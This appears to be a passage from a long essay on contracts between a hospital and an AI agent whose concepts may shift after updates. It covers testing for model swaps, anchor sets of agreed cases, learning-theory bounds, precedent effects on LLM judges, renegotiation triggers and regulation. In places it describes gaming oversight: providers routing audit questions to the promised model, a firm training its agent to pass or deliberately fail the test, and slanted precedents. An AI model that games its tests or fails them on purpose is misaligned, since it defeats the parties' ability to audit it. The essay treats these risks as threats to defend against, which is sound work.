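An alarm from either test shows that something has changed, but not whether the judge now reads "patient record" differently, and it doesn't restore the old judge. Recording which model answered can't replace testing, since Claude Fable 5.1 reported the same model name in both of Facchini's runs. The tests also assume that the provider isn't trying to cheat. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise the test questions and send only those to the promised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that swaps the model on only a random share of requests, which is harder to catch. The hospital could make cheating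 harder by writing test questions that look like real disputes.

A cryptographic proof would be stronger. The provider would publish a fingerprint of the weights at signing and later prove that a particular verdict came from those weights, without revealing them. Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system, zkLLM, needs several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which they consider far too slow for busy servers. That delay seems tolerable for a handful of disputes a year, although the strongest models are likely to be much larger. Another system, TOPLOC, needs much less computation. Both systems need the provider's cooperation, and a proof about the weights wouldn't cover a safety filter that blocks the verdict afterwards.

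### Escrow and promises to preserve

Escrow might let the parties keep using a closed model after its retirement. The provider would deposit a copy of the weights with a neutral third party, which would run the judge for the hospital and the firm once the provider stopped. Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes make such arrangements for its source code. But the weights are the most valuable thing an AI developer has, and a leak would cost it far more than one customer's contract is worth. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's page on retirements offers escrow. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, which would also keep the judge available as long as OpenAI agreed to it.

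Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A retired judge could therefore be revived, but the promise gives customers no right to use it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process under these commitments. The company hopes to make past models available again at some point. Storing weights is cheap compared with serving models. *On model weight preservation*, by haggstrom, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models.

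### Fixing the wording

Even with the same weights and an exactly repeated calculation, the judge would still be sensitive to how someone describes the case. At signing, the parties can agree on a template that fixes the question, the permitted answers and their order, leaving only the facts to add. They can also have the judge answer each case in several forms, such as "Did B comply?" and "Did B breach the agreement?", with the options in both orders, and accept a verdict only if all the forms lead to the same one. The extra runs take little compute. But close cases, which the parties most need decided, would more often end without a verdict, and the interim rule would then govern whether B may share its trained model.

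## Can shared examples and test cases fix a term's meaning?

A frozen interpreter preserves one old reading of "patient record", including its mistakes. The hospital and the firm could instead attach an anchor set, a list of cases with agreed verdicts, and require every new version of B to reproduce those verdicts, whatever concepts it uses. The anchors also have to guide B on cases that aren't on the list. This is harder than what the hotel ratings that Ciliberto and colleagues record have to do, since each rating settles only one hotel on the same evidence.

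### Building an anchor set

The parties need clear cases, edge cases where a sensible person might hesitate, and near misses, which resemble a clear case but get the opposite verdict because of one detail. Each party should judge the cases separately before comparing answers. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends that at least two experts label a sample independently. If they keep disagreeing, the rule is usually ambiguous and should be reviewed.

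The parties write down the verdict and a short reason for every case they agree on. They also keep some cases hidden from the firm. After each update, B decides every case, and a wrong verdict could oblige the parties to review the agreement.

A small set for the patient-records clause might look like this:

| Kind | What B does | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Sends a patient's file to an insurance company | Breached | An outsider can read the patient's details |
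| Clear | Returns a patient's file to the hospital | Complied | The hospital is not a third party |
| Clear | Publishes the average length of stay of last year's 40,000 patients | Complied | The figure reveals nothing about any one patient |
| Near miss | Publishes the average length of stay on a ward that had one patient | Breached | The average is that patient's stay |
| Near miss | Sends another company a blank patient form | Complied | The form contains no patient's details |
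| Edge | Sends a university a file without the name but with the date of birth and postcode | Breached | The university could work out who the patient is |
| Edge | Stores an encrypted file with a backup company that has no key | Complied | The company can't read the file |
| Edge | Gives a file to a court that has ordered the firm to produce it | Complied | The parties did not mean to forbid what the law requires |

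The held-back cases should test the same distinctions with different facts. For example, one case could have B publish the average age of patients with a disease that only one person in the region has.

### How many examples are enough?

A simplified version of this problem has an answer in learning theory. Suppose the term's one correct meaning belongs to a finite set $H$ of candidates. B sees $m$ examples drawn at random and adopts any candidate that classifies them all correctly.

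B could still adopt a bad candidate by luck. A candidate that is wrong on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all cases fits $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such candidates, so the chance that any of them fits is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

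Suppose the parties can sort disclosures into 20 kinds, and the clause either allows or forbids each kind. The clause then has $2^{20}$ candidate meanings, or about a million. For 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) that B errs on fewer than 2% of cases ($\varepsilon = 0.02$), they need $(13.86 + 3.00)/0.02$, or 843 examples.

If the parties knew all 20 kinds in advance, one example of each would settle the meaning. The bound is much larger because it assumes that examples arrive at random, so a rare kind may not appear for a long time. An anchor set falls between these two cases. People choose its edge cases because they are difficult, which probably makes them more informative than random examples, but the bound doesn't strictly apply to examples chosen this way.

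Testing whether an agent has the right meaning takes fewer cases than teaching it that meaning. An updated B already has its own interpretation of the term, so there is only one candidate to check and $\ln|H|$ drops out of the formula, leaving 150 cases. If the cases are chosen at random, a version of B that was wrong on 2% of cases would get all 150 right less than 5% of the time. The test works only if B and its developers haven't seen the cases, so the parties hold some back.

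### What an ontology change does to the guarantee

The figure of 843 applies only if B's candidate meanings include the right one. If an update merges *patient record* and *hospital statistics* into *health data*, B has to treat the file sent to the insurer and the average length of stay alike, so none of its candidates fits the table. The parties will at least discover the mismatch, because B will fail the test.

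Both figures, 843 and 150, assume that later cases come from the same distribution as the examples, and a violation of this assumption is harder to notice. If an update lets B train models, it adds a 21st kind of disclosure, which raises the required number of examples by only 35 under the formula. But none of the 843 old examples involves a trained model, because B couldn't make one, so they are equally consistent with a meaning that allows B to share models and one that forbids it. Adding more examples of the old kinds wouldn't change that. If trained models make up 10% of B's new cases, B could be wrong on almost 12% of cases instead of 2%.

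An anchor set is therefore much better at detecting a merge than a split. If B's concept of a record splits into files, summaries and trained models, B can still pass the test by reproducing every old verdict, even though those verdicts don't settle whether a trained model counts as a record.

### "Grue" and rule-following

The philosopher Nelson Goodman stated a more general form of this objection in 1955. He defined "grue" to apply to anything that people examine before a certain date and find to be green, and to anything else that is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue. The mention of a date doesn't rule out "grue", because someone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to mention a date to define "green".

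Goodman's answer was to extend the words that have long been used successfully. That would rule out silly readings of "record", but it wouldn't help us choose between two ordinary ones.

Saul Kripke drew a similar problem from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. His example is a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Their past sums fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke argued that nothing in the person's past behaviour or state of mind shows that they meant addition. Citing a second rule to interpret the first doesn't help, because the second rule can also be interpreted in more than one way.

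The patient-records table has the same kind of gap, even though it uses no invented words. On one reading, an item is a record if it contains a patient's details in a form the recipient can read. On another, it is a record if the recipient can get those details out of it by any means. Both readings fit all eight verdicts, but only the second covers a trained model that recites patients' notes.

Trained models can diverge in the same way. Anthropic describes an experiment in which two models learned identical preferences about cheese. One had first been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. Each model then extended the preferences in line with the explanation in its own documents.

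A follow-up with Google's Gemini 3 Flash is more encouraging. *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that after similar preparation, training on example conversations gave the model traits that held up in situations unlike the examples. So models may often generalize from examples as intended, at least when they also know the reasons behind them. This supports including the reasons in the anchor set, but both experiments relied on training the models, and the hospital doesn't control how the firm trains B.

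### Agreeing only on the cases that come up

A practical reply to Goodman and Kripke is that the parties only need to agree on what "record" means in the cases they will meet, not in every possible case. People add up bills without first refuting Kripke's argument, and his own solution relies on agreement within a community rather than a hidden fact about what each speaker means.

The reply works for the file sent to another company, because that case will keep coming up in slightly different forms and a B that passes 150 fresh tests will very likely handle the next one correctly. It doesn't work for the trained model, a case the parties encounter but never included in the set. If somebody had thought of it at signing, they could have added a ninth row and avoided the dispute, but the solution would have come from that person's foresight rather than from the list.

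The reasons in the table are more help with new cases than the verdicts are. B may not send the university a nameless file because the university could work out who the patient is, which suggests judging what B shares by what the recipient can find out. By that standard, whether B may share its model depends on the buyer, since the model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested reproduced notes mainly for people who already knew a patient's appointment details. But the firm could point out that the backup company may hold an encrypted file because it can't read it, and argue that nobody can read a model's weights either. Both sides would be relying on reasons they had agreed on.

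### Versioned contracts and scenario libraries

An anchor set has to grow to cover cases like this one. Companies that run agents have a similar problem whenever they change a model or a policy, and two papers from late 2026 describe how to manage it.

Song separates the rules, the situations that test them and the test data. A "behavior contract" contains the rules, each with a permanent number. A scenario library describes situations in plain language and lists the rules that each one tests. It has to include ordinary, borderline and hostile situations, as well as ones where evidence is missing, and Song suggests starting with 8 to 20. The test data contain the inputs and the experts' verdicts. The rules never refer to the tests, so engineers can add tests without editing the contract. The contract gets a new version number only when the required behaviour changes.

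In the dispute about the trained model, the hospital might add "B shares a trained model: breached" to the anchor set. If the original promise didn't settle the case, this entry gives B a new duty, so it belongs in a new version of the agreement and needs the firm's consent, even if the hospital calls it one more test of an old rule. An entry about a file sent by email instead of by post only adds a test.

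*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts requirements into those to preserve, transform, add or retire when a deployment changes. The hospital would preserve the ban on sending files to insurers. It might transform an example about paper charts into one about database entries, add a rule on trained models, and retire an example about a system that no longer exists. The paper also records "unknown" and "not run" separately from "pass" and "fail", so that B can't pass a case by failing to decide it.

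Neither paper shows that its method works better than a simpler one. One of Song's two case studies involves a small program with no language model, and the other uses invented numbers to illustrate the idea. Liu and colleagues say they haven't yet demonstrated a benefit.

One reported test compared how well an old model and its replacement recognised intent in 100 labelled items. The old model got 75 right and the new one 79. Both were right on 72 items and wrong on 18. The new model got seven items right that the old one had missed, but missed three that the old one had got right. A revised prompt that asked the new model to check itself fixed two of its 21 errors and introduced another. If one of the three lost items had been the sale of a patient's file, the higher total would have been of little use to the hospital. The hospital should require the new model to get every clear anchor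 right, rather than accept an average score.

But a single wrong verdict may also be due to chance. Liu and colleagues cite a study of coding agents in which hard tasks flipped between pass and fail at a median rate of 13%, whether the researchers changed the software around the model or just reran everything. The parties should therefore rerun the old B alongside the new one to see how many verdicts change by chance.

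Song deals with randomness by running each case three to five times and passing it only if every run succeeds. For safety rules, every case must pass. This is very strict for a large set of cases. If B gave the right verdict 99.9% of the time and had to decide 150 cases three times each, it would still fail the whole test more than a third of the time. The parties could require every run to be correct on the clear cases and accept a majority verdict on the others.

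### Do examples make models interpret rules more consistently?

Written rules alone allow models to disagree often. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations.

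Precedents can capture a group's judgments better than written rules. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared the two on five tasks: moderating comments for three Reddit communities and rating the toxicity of posts for two groups of people. To use precedents, a language model looked at the 15 most similar past cases and decided which applied, and those cases then determined the verdict. On four tasks, the precedent-based verdicts matched the group's own decisions 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more often than those of a model with written rules. On the fifth, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

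People who followed the same procedure gained 16.0 to 23.3 points on the same four tasks. When people read the precedents but could decide as they liked, they did not do significantly better on those tasks than people with rules. This suggests that the anchors should bind B rather than just illustrate the clause, although Chen and Zhang didn't test non-binding precedents with language models. Their new cases came from the same sources as the precedents, so the results provide little evidence about a new kind of case.

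The benefit also depends on the model. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice or a probability instead of text. They gave each model the five past cases most similar to the post being judged. Jev generally became more accurate, but Laya often just flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. An anchor set that helps one version of B might therefore only make the next version stricter or more lenient.

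*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment on what models take from a precedent. Each model received a written policy, a request such as a refund, and three past cases. The past cases' facts or recorded decisions varied while the request stayed the same. The main test used 65 requests under paraphrases of nine real policies. All were close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. The past cases were near-copies of the request with a few details changed.

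Changing the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 points. But with the decisions removed, the model approved the request 26.2 points less often after seeing past cases that deserved approval than after seeing ones that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker next to the deserving cases. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects, at 32.7 and 21.0 points. The effect of the facts was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so it wasn't just a correction of mistakes.

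When the past cases were variants of a different request under the same policy, the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9.0 points, while the facts still moved it by 22.3 points in the opposite direction. This is closer to the hospital's situation, since nothing in the table is a near-copy of a trained model. If contract terms work like refund policies, a list full of leaked files marked "breached" could make a trained model look harmless by comparison. Clear cases seem safer, since decisions on other requests had no detectable effect on requests that DeepSeek always denied without precedents.

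The parties should also test B with the whole agreement in its prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models judge a rule more leniently when it appears within a full set of rules than alone. Depending on the model, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules showed a statistically significant change. Even if B passes every anchor when given only the confidentiality clause, it might excuse some of the same breaches when given the full contract.

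Rewriting the clause is an alternative to adding examples. He et al. had a model revise five rules until 12 ways of reading them mostly gave the same verdict. In one revision, "respect everyone's privacy" became "not infringe upon anyone's privacy", and a measure of disagreement fell from 0.345 to 0.096. But revisions can change what a rule requires. He et al. note that one changed whether a response had to oppose torture or only avoid promoting it, and they acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author meant. An anchor set can help catch such changes, because a rewritten clause that reverses an agreed verdict has changed the agreement.

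### Labelling costs and wrong verdicts

Song considers experts' time the usual bottleneck in building a set of cases. If two people each spend ten minutes on each of 843 cases, the work takes a combined 281 hours. A language model can write a hundred variations of each of the eight cases in the table, but most of those 800 would test the same few distinctions, so they would not be independent examples. Song also requires experts to check generated cases before adding them to the trusted set.

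Mistakes in the verdicts can spread to new decisions. Yao and colleagues stored past cases for a set of invented policies and reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions. This shifted DeepSeek's decisions toward the errors by about 18 points when the errors were random, and by 40 when they were in the cases that the search ranked as most similar. A party that wanted to influence B would need to add only a few slanted verdicts among the cases that the search would rank as most similar. Having a model decide each stored case again before use removed most of the shift but introduced new errors. A contract can't easily use this remedy, since the agreed verdicts are supposed to overrule the model.

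### Cases in obsolete concepts

A shared example can go out of date when the concepts used to describe it change. Suppose one example says that B breaches the agreement if it sends a record to a laboratory. After B's concept of a record splits, the new B can't tell whether "record" in the example means a file, a summary or something else, so it can't use the example to decide what counts as a breach.

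In the notation $f_B(c) = r(d(c))$, the parties have stored the old description $d(c)$ when they should have stored the case $c$ itself. They could keep the actual file (with an invented patient), the log entry and the recipient's contract, and let each version of B describe them in its own concepts. But nobody can store everything about a case. At signing, people might not have recorded what the laboratory already knew about the patients, which the updated B may consider the most important fact. The parties then have to add the missing fact or retire the case. Song allows people to retire obsolete cases after a formal review, but never to drop a failing case just to let a new version pass.

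### Training to the test

If the firm can see the anchors, it can train B to give the right verdicts on them, whatever B does elsewhere. This can happen unintentionally, because developers who fix each failure as it appears will gradually fit B to the test. A change can also end up in a part of B's behaviour that the test doesn't measure, just as the investors' bias moved from the amounts to the funding decisions.

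Held-back cases help, but if the hospital holds them, it could write unfair ones after seeing how the new B behaves. The parties can prevent this by having people who don't work on B agree on all the cases at signing, then giving the cases to a neutral third party and keeping a hash of the collection.

The supply of held-back cases also runs out. Song moves any held-back case that developers inspect into the ordinary tests and replaces it with a new one. For a contract, it is safer to prepare the replacements at signing, because the parties may no longer agree on the verdicts after an update. Ten updates with 150 fresh cases each would require 1,500 cases.

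### Which precedent is closest?

The parties may agree on every case in the set and still disagree about which one the new case resembles. The hospital will compare the trained model to the file without names. The firm will compare it to the published average, since the model and the average both combine data from thousands of patients.

Software can find the closest case by turning each description into a list of numbers and measuring the distance between the lists, as Mazzoni and Failla did. The answer is definite but depends on the concepts of the model that produces the numbers. Someone also has to decide how many cases to consult. Chen and Zhang found that accuracy stopped improving after three or five precedents for some groups but was still rising at ten for another, and that results with very few precedents were unpredictable. A party that could set the number after seeing the case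 might therefore be able to get the verdict it wants.

Courts have the same difficulty. Mazzoni and Failla note that, in legal theory, the hard part of deciding like cases alike is saying which features make them alike. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that when rules and precedents don't settle a case, a court must balance competing interests. In the case of the trained model, this would mean weighing patients' privacy against the value of the firm's work. A list of cases can't do that weighing, so the parties still need an interpreter whose decision both will accept.

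## When should an update force the parties to agree again?

An update can give B abilities that no old judge understands and no agreed case covers. The hospital and the firm then have to talk, and a trigger determines when they do. If the trigger goes off too rarely, B may share its trained model before anyone has asked whether that is allowed. If it goes off too often, the parties waste time confirming a clause that no update has affected, and each review gives a party the chance to reopen terms it has come to regret.

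### Four possible triggers

The broadest trigger is any change to B's model. The firm knows when it retrains B, but the hospital depends on the firm to report it. If the firm rents the model, it may not know about changes either, which is why *Auditing a Moving Target* argues that providers should have to announce them. The hospital can require the firm to announce changes too, but a firm that rents its model can only pass on what the provider reveals.

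This trigger also misses changes outside the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a company that uses AI to rank job applicants. The company adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, which may change the system's risks without any new code or training data. In another example, a hospital's ward alarm uses a risk score from a separate AI system to set its sensitivity. When the score's provider improves it for elderly patients, the alarm may work less well, although nobody has changed the alarm itself. B's verdicts could change in the same way if the firm replaced a tool that labels files for B.

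If the parties extended the trigger to every place where CERRE says a system can change, including prompts, tools, data sources, safety filters and human supervision, routine work would set it off almost every week. The firm could then release a trivial update just to reopen the price. It could also avoid a review by calling an update a test, since developers often try a new version on a random share of users before releasing it. The clause should therefore treat any version that handles the hospital's real files as an update, even if it is only on trial.

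Failure on the anchor set is a narrower trigger. Whoever runs the test can observe a failure, so a neutral third party is the best choice to run it. Updates that leave the agreed verdicts unchanged don't set off this trigger, but as the previous section explained, the test misses any new kind of case that nobody put on the list. The firm can train B to pass the test. It can also train B to fail, and that risk is easier to overlook. If a failed test reopens the whole agreement, a firm that wants to escape a low fee could train B to give a few wrong answers.

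A request from either party can also trigger a review. Both sides can observe a request, and it can cover things that no test measures. If the hospital's staff read that models can recite their training data, they can ask for a review that day. This trigger fails when only the party that benefits from a change has noticed it. It is also the easiest trigger to abuse, because a party can ask when a delay would hurt the other most. The agreement could require the requester to describe a specific case that the text doesn't settle, and to pay for the review if the text does settle it.

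If the parties wait for a dispute before agreeing again, they avoid unnecessary reviews. People usually handle gaps in contracts this way, because most gaps in most contracts never matter. But the hospital can dispute only what it knows about, and it may not find out that B has shared a model until the notes turn up somewhere, when it's too late to undo the disclosure. A dispute works better as a trigger for mistakes that money can repair, such as an unpaid invoice. Even then, a party that wants new terms can abuse the trigger by starting a dispute over an old one.

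### How many wrong verdicts should count?

A test-based trigger needs a number. The earlier figure of 150 random cases gives a 95% chance ($1 - 0.98^{150}$) of revealing that an update has changed 2% of B's verdicts, so it seems reasonable to call a review after a single wrong one. But models sometimes contradict themselves. If an unchanged B contradicts its recorded verdict 1% of the time, independently from case to case, the chance of at least one contradiction is

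$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 0.78.$$

With zero tolerance, an update that changed nothing would therefore force a review more than three times out of four. The parties can reduce these false alarms by requiring more contradictions before a review, but they will then miss more real changes. The table shows both effects for 150 cases. A changed B contradicts the record on about 3% of cases, because the 1% noise adds to the 2% real disagreement.

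| Contradictions needed for a review | False alarm if B hasn't changed | Real change caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 99% |
| 2 | 44% | 94% |
| 3 | 19% | 82% |
| 4 | 6% | 65% |
| 5 | 2% | 46% |

The right choice depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let $\pi$ be the share of updates that really change B's verdicts, $F$ the cost of a needless review and $M$ the cost of a missed change. If a threshold of $k$ contradictions gives a false-alarm rate $\alpha_k$ and misses a share $\beta_k$ of real changes, the expected cost per update is

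$$(1-\pi)\,\alpha_k F + \pi\,\beta_k M.$$

Suppose one update in ten makes a real change. Zero tolerance is then the best rule only if a missed change is at least 60 times as bad as a needless review. If it is between about 20 and 60 times as bad, the parties should wait for two contradictions, and if it is between about 7 and 20 times as bad, for three. A leak of patients' notes could easily be hundreds of times as bad as an afternoon's review, so the hospital may be right to choose zero tolerance even though only about one alarm in eight would be real. But people who expect false alarms tend to stop reading them carefully.

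Testing more cases improves both rates. With 600 cases and a threshold of 11 contradictions, false alarms fall to 4% and the test catches 97% of real changes. But each update would then use up 600 fresh cases, which someone has to write and label.

It would take less work to run each of the 150 cases three times and use the majority verdict. If contradictions are spread randomly across the cases, this lowers the false-alarm rate under zero tolerance from 78% to about 4%, and the test still catches 95% of real changes. But they probably aren't. Suppose B is certain about 147 cases and its answers to the other three are coin tosses. The average rate of contradiction is still 1%, but the false-alarm rate is 88%, and taking the majority of three runs doesn't lower it.

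The third party can find such cases by running the old B many times at signing, and leave them out of the count. This removes the false alarms but also weakens the test, because close cases are probably where a change of concepts would show first. As a compromise, the third party can record how often the old B gave each answer and look for a shift in that rate. If B said "breached" in half of its runs on a case at signing and now says it in every run, it has probably changed.

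These thresholds apply only to the less clear cases, since B still has to get every clear anchor right. The parties should also compare each new version with the verdicts recorded at signing, rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, ten updates that each change 0.5% of verdicts could add up to a 5% change without any single comparison looking unusual.

### How regulators decide which updates need review

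Regulators of AI products have the same problem, since they can't re-examine a product after every update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get some updates approved in advance by submitting a plan, which it reviews together with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

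Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission and includes a flowchart and example scenarios. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance of this kind creates no legally enforceable duties.

The EU's AI Act instead specifies which changes need a new review. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass another after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system's release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

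The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the rule on substantial modifications. The new text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) matches the wording on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which does not yet include the amendments. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that a substantially modified system should count as a new one, and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

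artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the definition vague. CERRE gives a case very close to B's. A vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated. The AI Office, which belongs to the Commission, was still preparing guidelines in June 2026, and the high-risk rules don't apply until late 2027 at the earliest, so there is no practice to learn from yet.

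Both rules exempt changes that somebody planned and assessed beforehand, but they differ in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for recruitment or education, do the assessment themselves with no outside body involved. CERRE observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and that a broad definition leaves fewer later changes to review.

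The hospital would do better to follow the FDA and approve the firm's plan at signing. The plan might let the firm retrain B on new data of the same kind and correct its errors, provided that the new version passes the test. Any other change would need a review. A list of permitted changes handles unforeseen changes better than a list of forbidden ones. For example, B's ability to train models and rent sub-agents would have triggered a review because it wasn't on the list, even though nobody had thought of it.

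Another advantage is that new abilities are easier to observe than new concepts. But the plan wouldn't catch a change of concepts that came with ordinary retraining. The two public rules aren't designed to catch this either. They cover safety, performance and purpose, and B could become more accurate at its work while its idea of a record shifted.

CERRE recommends keeping routine updates outside the EU rule so that providers don't avoid improving their systems. Its project had support or input from companies that would benefit from this, including Apple and Microsoft, though the author alone is responsible for the conclusions. CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects that a substantial change didn't affect. The same approach would reduce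 the hospital's costs, because a review of B's confidentiality clause needn't reopen the payment terms.

### What governs until they agree?

The interim rule probably matters more than the choice of trigger, because it determines what each side gets by refusing to agree.

Suppose the firm could earn €100,000 by sharing its trained model, and that this would cost the hospital €30,000 in expected claims and lost trust. If B may not share the model until the parties agree, the firm has to buy the hospital's consent. If they split the €70,000 net gain equally, the firm pays €65,000 and the hospital ends up €35,000 better off. If B may share the model until the parties agree, the firm shares it and pays nothing, and the hospital loses €30,000. The firm shares the model under either interim rule, but the hospital is €65,000 better off under the first, at the firm's expense.

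Now suppose the harm would be €300,000. If sharing is banned, B doesn't share the model and nobody pays. If sharing is permitted, the hospital has to pay the firm not to share it, and if they split the gain equally, the hospital pays €200,000. Patients take no part in either negotiation, so they are protected only to the extent that the hospital counts their losses as its own.

There are three common interim rules, and each favours a different party:

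- Keeping the old meaning favours whoever benefits from it, since that party has no reason to hurry. It also settles less than it seems to, because the old meaning of "record" gives no verdict on the trained model. The rule has to add whether B may do what the old meaning leaves undecided.
- Suspending duties favours the party that owes the more important one. If the firm's duty of confidentiality lapses during the talks, it could sell the files. If B's access and the hospital's payments stop instead, the files are safer, but the hospital loses the analysis and the firm loses its income.
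- Ending the agreement favours the party that already has what it wanted. A firm that holds the files and a year's fees in advance can leave more comfortably than the hospital can, unless the duty of confidentiality survives. The consent-or-end rule in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* comes close to this, and would let the firm use a major update as a way out.

It seems better to pause only the actions that the parties can't undo. B would continue its established analyses and the hospital would keep paying, but B would not send out anything new whose status is undecided. Wrongly delaying a sale costs the firm some money, but the hospital can never recall a released model that reveals patients' notes. This rule gives the hospital an incentive to delay, so the agreement should also set a deadline for its reply and a penalty for missing it.

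### Hold-up and the design of renegotiation

Every trigger that reopens the price worsens what economists call the hold-up problem, in which the prospect of renegotiation discourages people from investing beforehand. Suppose the firm could adapt B to the hospital's unusual file format for €50,000. This would create €80,000 of value, but only in work for this hospital. Once the firm has spent the money, the hospital can use the next review to demand a better price, because the firm can't use the adaptation anywhere else. If they split the €80,000 equally, the firm gets back only €40,000 of its €50,000. A firm that expects this won't adapt B, and the two sides together miss out on a €30,000 gain.

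Oliver Hart and John Moore gave the standard analysis in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). A buyer and a seller sign a contract, make investments that are useful mainly if they trade with each other, and then learn what the good is worth and what it costs to produce. They can't describe all the possibilities in advance. A court can verify whether they traded, but not the value, the cost, or who was at fault if they didn't trade. The parties also can't commit not to renegotiate. Hart and Moore showed that under these conditions the parties generally invest too little, whatever prices they write into the contract.

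Agents meet some of these assumptions better than people do. They can negotiate at almost no cost, as the trades in Anthropic's market suggest. A court could use their logs to determine who refused to perform, which would weaken one cause of the problem. But Hart and Moore assume that both parties see the same situation once it arises, even if they can't prove it to a court. After an ontology change, A may consider an act a leak while B considers it a sale of numbers.

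A contract can reduce hold-up by setting the rules for renegotiation. In *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Dewatripont, Rey and Aghion, 1994), the contract sets a default outcome in case talks fail and gives one party all the bargaining power. If the firm has that power, it can offer the hospital only slightly more than the default. The firm then keeps nearly all of the €80,000 from adapting B, so it has good reason to spend the €50,000. Because the hospital gets little more than the default, the default has to reward the hospital's own investments. If it entitles the hospital to a certain amount of analysis, and analysis is worth more when the records are clean, the hospital still has a reason to clean them. The parties choose an amount that gives it enough reason to do so.

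Ordinary clauses can produce both features. A court can order a party to carry out the default, a remedy called specific performance. A penalty for delay weakens the bargaining position of the party that pays it. Dewatripont and colleagues mention an equivalent, a deposit returned without interest. At an interest rate of 4%, a deposit of €1 million would cost the hospital about €110 in lost interest for each day it held out.

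This design needs a default that a court can enforce. A court could enforce "Analyse 10,000 files a month for the existing fee" because someone can count the files. It could enforce "Continue to apply the old meaning of *patient record*" only if the parties have kept an interpreter that can still apply that meaning. The theory also assumes that each investment mainly benefits the party that makes it. Che and Hausch showed in 1999 that a contract may be no better than none if investments directly benefit the other side and the parties can't rule out renegotiation. Work that makes B more careful with patients' files is such an investment, so the agreement should require it outright instead of relying on incentives.

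A party may also make the review expensive. In Muramoto's *Strategic Determination of Renegotiation Costs* (2013), one party can choose an action that raises the cost of renegotiating. The parties never renegotiate in the model's equilibrium, but the threat of an expensive renegotiation wins that party a larger share at the outset than its bargaining power would otherwise give it. The firm could do this by building B so that only its own engineers can test it. A hospital that expects every review to be long and costly might then accept worse terms at signing. It can protect itself by insisting that the agreement give it the right to test each version of B, with a fixed procedure and a limit on costs.

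Papers by Simon Grant, Jeffrey Kline and John Quiggin from 2012 and 2014 come closest to the problem of ontology change. They model parties who can sincerely disagree about which event has occurred, because their language is imprecise or because they are aware of different possibilities. A detailed contract shares risks better but gives the parties more to disagree about. Because they know that disputes may arise and are costly, they may prefer a simpler contract, or fixed damages that need less interpretation.

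The hospital and the firm could apply this by setting a charge for any output above a certain size that leaves the firm's network without the hospital's approval, whether or not it counts as a record. A and B can both measure a file's size, so they would avoid arguing over what counts as a record. However, the charge would sometimes fall on harmless outputs and miss short but revealing ones.

Agents fit this model's main assumption fairly well, since two language models can disagree about a term without either cheating. The parties also have to judge how likely a dispute is. For familiar cases, they can test A and B on the same examples and count the disagreements. They can't do this for cases that neither can yet describe, so any charge they set for those will be partly a guess.

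### How agents might reach new shared terms

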